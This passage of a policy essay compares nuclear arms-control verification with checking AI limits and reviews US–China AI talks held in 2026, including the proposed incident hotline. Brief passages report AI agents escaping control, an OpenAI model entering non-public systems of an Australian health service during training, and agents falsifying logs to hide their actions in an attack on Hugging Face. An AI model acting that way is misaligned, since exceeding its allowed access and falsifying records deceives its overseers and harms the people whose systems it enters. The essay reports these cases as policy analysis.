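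Actual treaties have used much simpler tools. Under New START, inspectors could use basic radiation detectors to confirm that an object was *not* nuclear. Persbo and Bjorningstad conclude that some uncertainty is unavoidable, because certainty would require opening the warhead.

A modern AI chip is much harder to authenticate than the British–Norwegian box. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and an opponent might need to alter very few of them. A trusted chip may still be possible despite the slow progress, because these projects were small and had no deadline, and AI rivals in a crisis would spend far more. But no government has yet trusted such an instrument to verify a rival's warheads, so the scenarios can't be based on a finished method.

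### How long it took

| Agreement | Talks begin | Governments agree | Verification begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and ABM | November 1969 | May 1972 | At once, with existing satellites |
| INF | November 1981 | December 1987 | July 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 1980 | January 1993 | June 1997 |
| New START | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | April 2011 |
| Trilateral Initiative | September 1996 | Never | Never |
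| AI 2027, slowdown ending | June 2028 | July 2028 | From August 2028 |
| Veld's scenario | December 2027 | December 2027 | January 2028 |

In AI 2027, the first conversion of chip factories comes about two months after the summit and a year after China first sounds out the Americans in August 2027. The INF Treaty took almost seven years to reach its first inspections, including a long break after the Soviet Union walked out in 1983. The one-year figure is a somewhat fairer comparison, because both countries in the scenario are already working on verification by December 2027.

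Most of the INF delay was political. The first inspectors arrived less than seven months after the leaders signed. New START was quicker overall because its negotiators could draw on nearly two decades of inspection experience. Veld's first stage, in which inspectors watch over switched-off data centres within weeks, is therefore fast but not absurd if trained teams already exist. After the INF Treaty, the American inspection agency took on several more agreements and grew to 760 people, according to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

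Superintelligent negotiators could perhaps shorten seven years of talks to a few weeks, but the jointly designed equipment is harder to speed up. The Trilateral Initiative spent six years and the British–Norwegian project about nine on devices that perform very simple tests. In AI 2027, the rivals have to design, check and mass-produce something much more complicated in months.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

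Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Countries disclosed where their nuclear power stations and even missile bases were, so they could probably disclose the locations of data centres. He also points out that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. That history is a good reason to start with a limited agreement, but his argument covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips.

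Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it in half, but a government can delete a model in front of them and keep a copy on a drive in a safe. Chips are physical, but the capability that a treaty is meant to limit can move between them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors take measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Nobody has a comparable measurement that would show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

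Companies rather than armies own most AI chips, but the inspections at Magna and the chemical plants suggest that private ownership need not keep inspectors out. The larger difference is that AI companies have more to lose. Hercules could make other rocket motors, and hardly anyone outside the military missed the Pershing II, whereas AI companies have customers, investors and enormous debts that depend on their chips staying in use.

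China's record is the weakest part of the analogy. The INF Treaty and New START were agreements between Washington and Moscow, and China has never let another country's inspectors examine its nuclear forces. But international inspectors do visit Chinese chemical plants, and under a 1997 agreement with Russia and three Central Asian countries, China allows inspections of conventional forces near their shared borders. In about 2014, British specialists also met Chinese weapons scientists in Mianyang to discuss verification, but Plant found no sign of a second meeting.

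China will probably view limits on AI much as it views limits on nuclear weapons. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and notes that this gap gives China less incentive to accept limits. A country that is behind but catching up may see a cap as a way to keep it behind. Plan A offers China a tie instead, but enforcing it would require inspections that go well beyond anything China has accepted.

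Even the American and Russian inspections have lapsed. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China.

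The United States and Russia agreed in February that talks were urgent. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

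## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted any limit on the AI systems it may build. They had stated a few shared positions, begun official talks and promised to warn each other about serious incidents. There has been more time to judge whether an earlier pledge between them, about hacking, worked.

### Before 2026

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies. Both governments published the pledge, but it wasn't a treaty and didn't provide for inspectors. They also planned regular talks on cybercrime and a hotline for resolving problems with requests for help. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun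 in 2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, and that December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies. China denied the accusations.

The United States had some way to notice a violation, because the victims were American companies that could examine their own computers. Most promises about AI would concern work inside the other country, where there is no victim to report a violation.

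The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the talks focused on military uses. Washington sent technical experts, but Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. The talks produced no joint statement.

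That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI systems, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their published accounts of the meeting. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither leader made his restraint depend on the other's, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce the statement. This made it easy to agree on without inspectors, but it also means that neither country gave up anything it wanted to do.

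### The 2026 summits

Talks resumed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software weaknesses. President Trump visited Beijing in May, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists are a convenient first subject because neither government has to accuse the other.

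Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former US officials also thought the talks could give Washington intelligence about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to disclose less in the talks.

The first exchange took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead on trade for their governments, chaired it. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported on 21 September that they had agreed on an emergency hotline and that AI agents escaping human control were among the main concerns.

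Trump and Xi endorsed this at their Washington summit later that week. The White House announced the results on 25 September and China's State Council followed a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost the same:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
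| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The difference is harmless unless the two terms have different meanings, in which case an accident with an ordinary AI system might be reportable under the Chinese text and not under the American one. The summit's trade terms were much more exact, covering $30 billion of goods in each direction and at least 10 million tonnes of American coal for China in each of the next two years.

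The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crises, and a second group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters between their forces. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) indicates that a memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. A memorandum on AI accidents is unlikely to be quicker, since this one was unfinished after decades of encounters between ships and aircraft at sea.

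In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and said they were setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published summary of the dialogue mentioned only risks and benefits.

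### An unwritten promise about military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that the meeting brought no breakthrough. Washington had not yet published its own account.

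The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as Mint quoted him. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, noted that none of the written statements after the meeting included this.

The two halves of Bessent's sentence set different standards. Some warships carry guns that, once the crew switches them on, can shoot at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. Putting an AI system in control of such a gun might break the first half but not the second, since shooting down a missile may not be a major military action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

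Compliance would be hard to monitor even if the text were clear. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second takes part in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's advice unless their governments had clearly defined which decisions people must make. He added that China's army wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies. In AI 2027's race ending, both armed forces remove people from their decisions for much the same reason. The Shenzhen understanding would forbid that, but each country would have to trust the other to comply.

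This commitment covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form. Both governments published the same commitment in 2024, whereas this one rests on an American official's description of a private conversation. Xi's public remark about human control is consistent with it but doesn't mention weapons.

| Step | In writing? | Binding? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
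| Cyber theft pledge, September 2015 | Yes, by both governments | No | No inspectors; victims and intelligence agencies can notice theft |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No joint statement | No | There was nothing to check |
| Human control of nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Yes, by both | No | Nobody |
| Agreement to hold AI talks, May 2026 | Confirmed by officials on both sides | No | The meetings themselves are the evidence |
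| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, in two slightly different texts | No | No published procedure |
| Military AI, November 2026 | No | No | Nobody |

### Did the November talks happen?

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI by the end of November. As of 17 November, they had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had confirmed a meeting on the 27th, apparently of November, and were preparing for it through the trade talks. Writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Abiri (2026) still expected a meeting that month.

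Neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place, so the public can't tell whether the two countries kept their promise to talk. The meeting may have happened quietly or been postponed. The governments could also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, and The Korea Times had read the White House's wording in September as a reference to that summit.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) describes a dispute over American warnings to companies in China and reports that the countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government seems to have published an AI agenda item for Miami. Trade will probably take up much of the meeting. The AI talks are part of the trade channel, so they could also end if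 the truce fails.

### Chip rules and the refusal to slow down

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Until then, they could rent computing power in foreign data centres without buying the restricted chips. The rule, which is the measure Beijing most resents, also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. Mint reported that the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI talks, had directed and written it.

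China's foreign and commerce ministries objected at once, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On 1 December it said that American limits on remote computing and advanced chips were an attempt to suppress China's AI, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白* (2026). Washington still allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, but Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because they are developing their own chips. If he is right, an offer to sell more H200s would give China less reason for restraint than it once might have.

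Trump has ruled out slowing down. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". VOA reported that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, but also called for care about its "bad elements". Fox News reported that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations, by which he may have meant rules that each country writes for itself. An inspected slowdown like the one in Plan A would need a President who accepted rules that foreigners could check.

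Beijing has not offered a slowdown either. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of steering AI's development so that people benefit widely, and offered more talks with Washington. In November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked American visitors for more cooperation on AI and criticised treating technology as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). The Chinese government in AI 2027 makes large concessions to get a pause, but the real one has been asking the United States for fewer restrictions.

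### China's case for the United Nations

China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that Guo repeated this in his September remarks. A joint statement by China and the Netherlands also supports multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The Netherlands is a useful partner for Beijing because the chipmaking-equipment company ASML is Dutch.

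China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025, and the government suggested basing the organization there. The proposal emphasized sharing AI with developing countries and coordinating rules, and inspecting the leading companies was not its main purpose.

This preference is partly self-interested. Most UN members are developing countries, many of which want access to AI more than limits on it, and China can offer them models to download and adapt. American allies make up a smaller share of the UN than of the G7, where a recent meeting discussed a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. But China is right that AI affects everyone, and a deal between two governments would affect countries that had no say in it.

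A settlement that relies on inspections depends more on access to data centres than on the choice of forum. The UN can give inspectors a legal mandate, as it did in Iraq, but China and the United States can each veto any Security Council resolution to punish a violation. The two countries would still have to agree on what inspectors may see. MacCarthy and Schonander propose keeping both the Chinese organisation and the G7 idea separate from the bilateral talks.

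### What would count as an incident

The September texts don't define "incident", and later public statements don't specify who would answer the hotline or what should happen after a warning. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything involving nuclear command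 systems.

Triolo's threshold is the lower of the first two, and recent cases would meet it. EconoTimes reports that in June an OpenAI model in a training exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, so the case might not count as serious harm. A low threshold would produce more warnings and give the staff practice, but each warning would embarrass the country that sent it.

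Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that a government could mistake such an accident for an attack. A warning helps only if the other side has some reason to believe it. Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI agent in a power company's network and put the chance that Beijing sent it on purpose at 30 per cent. Beijing would send a message calling it an accident nine times out of ten if it was one, and six times out of ten if it wasn't. The message then lowers the estimate only to

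(0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.22

If the message must come with records so hard to fake that a guilty government could send it only one time in ten, the estimate falls to about 5 per cent. If no message comes in the first case, the estimate rises to 63 per cent. A government that doesn't know what its companies' agents have done would therefore look guilty if it kept quiet.

Triolo says both governments must first require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and that the channel would need technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Both conditions seem right, but even an honest company's records may be false. Reuters reported that, in the attack on Hugging Face, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Records detailed enough to persuade a rival could also expose a company's methods or a network's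 weaknesses. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects such information.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, goes further. It proposes that the two countries grade AI risks together and then agree on which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information. It also calls for some consequence for a government that doesn't report, which would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy. The proposal is not official policy, but it suggests that at least some people close to the Chinese side would accept more than a telephone line.

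### Whether to aim for arms control

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He reasons that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

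MacCarthy and Schonander share this low expectation and recommend only regular meetings where technical experts compare methods of testing models and containing dangerous ones. Neither country would adopt a safety measure in exchange for one from the other. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. So would China's policy of publishing its models' weights, because Beijing would see pressure on published models as a way to hold back its industry. They criticise McGuire for wanting eventual agreements that constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. They also think Triolo expects too much when he proposes shared red lines for cyberattacks and autonomous military escalation.

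Parallel action by the two governments suits measures that help a country whatever its rival does. A government that tests its models for dangerous abilities is safer even if the other tests nothing, so exchanging test methods could do some good without trust or inspection. But parallel action can produce a slowdown only if both governments decide that going slower is worthwhile whatever the other does. Kokotajlo hopes an American President will conclude roughly that.

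Modest talks are easier to justify if they prepare for firmer agreements. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and limits on releasing models might follow once trust grows, and Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. That growth was slow. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed SALT I nine years later. In Plan A, the United States and China go from rivalry to a full inspection deal by 2029.
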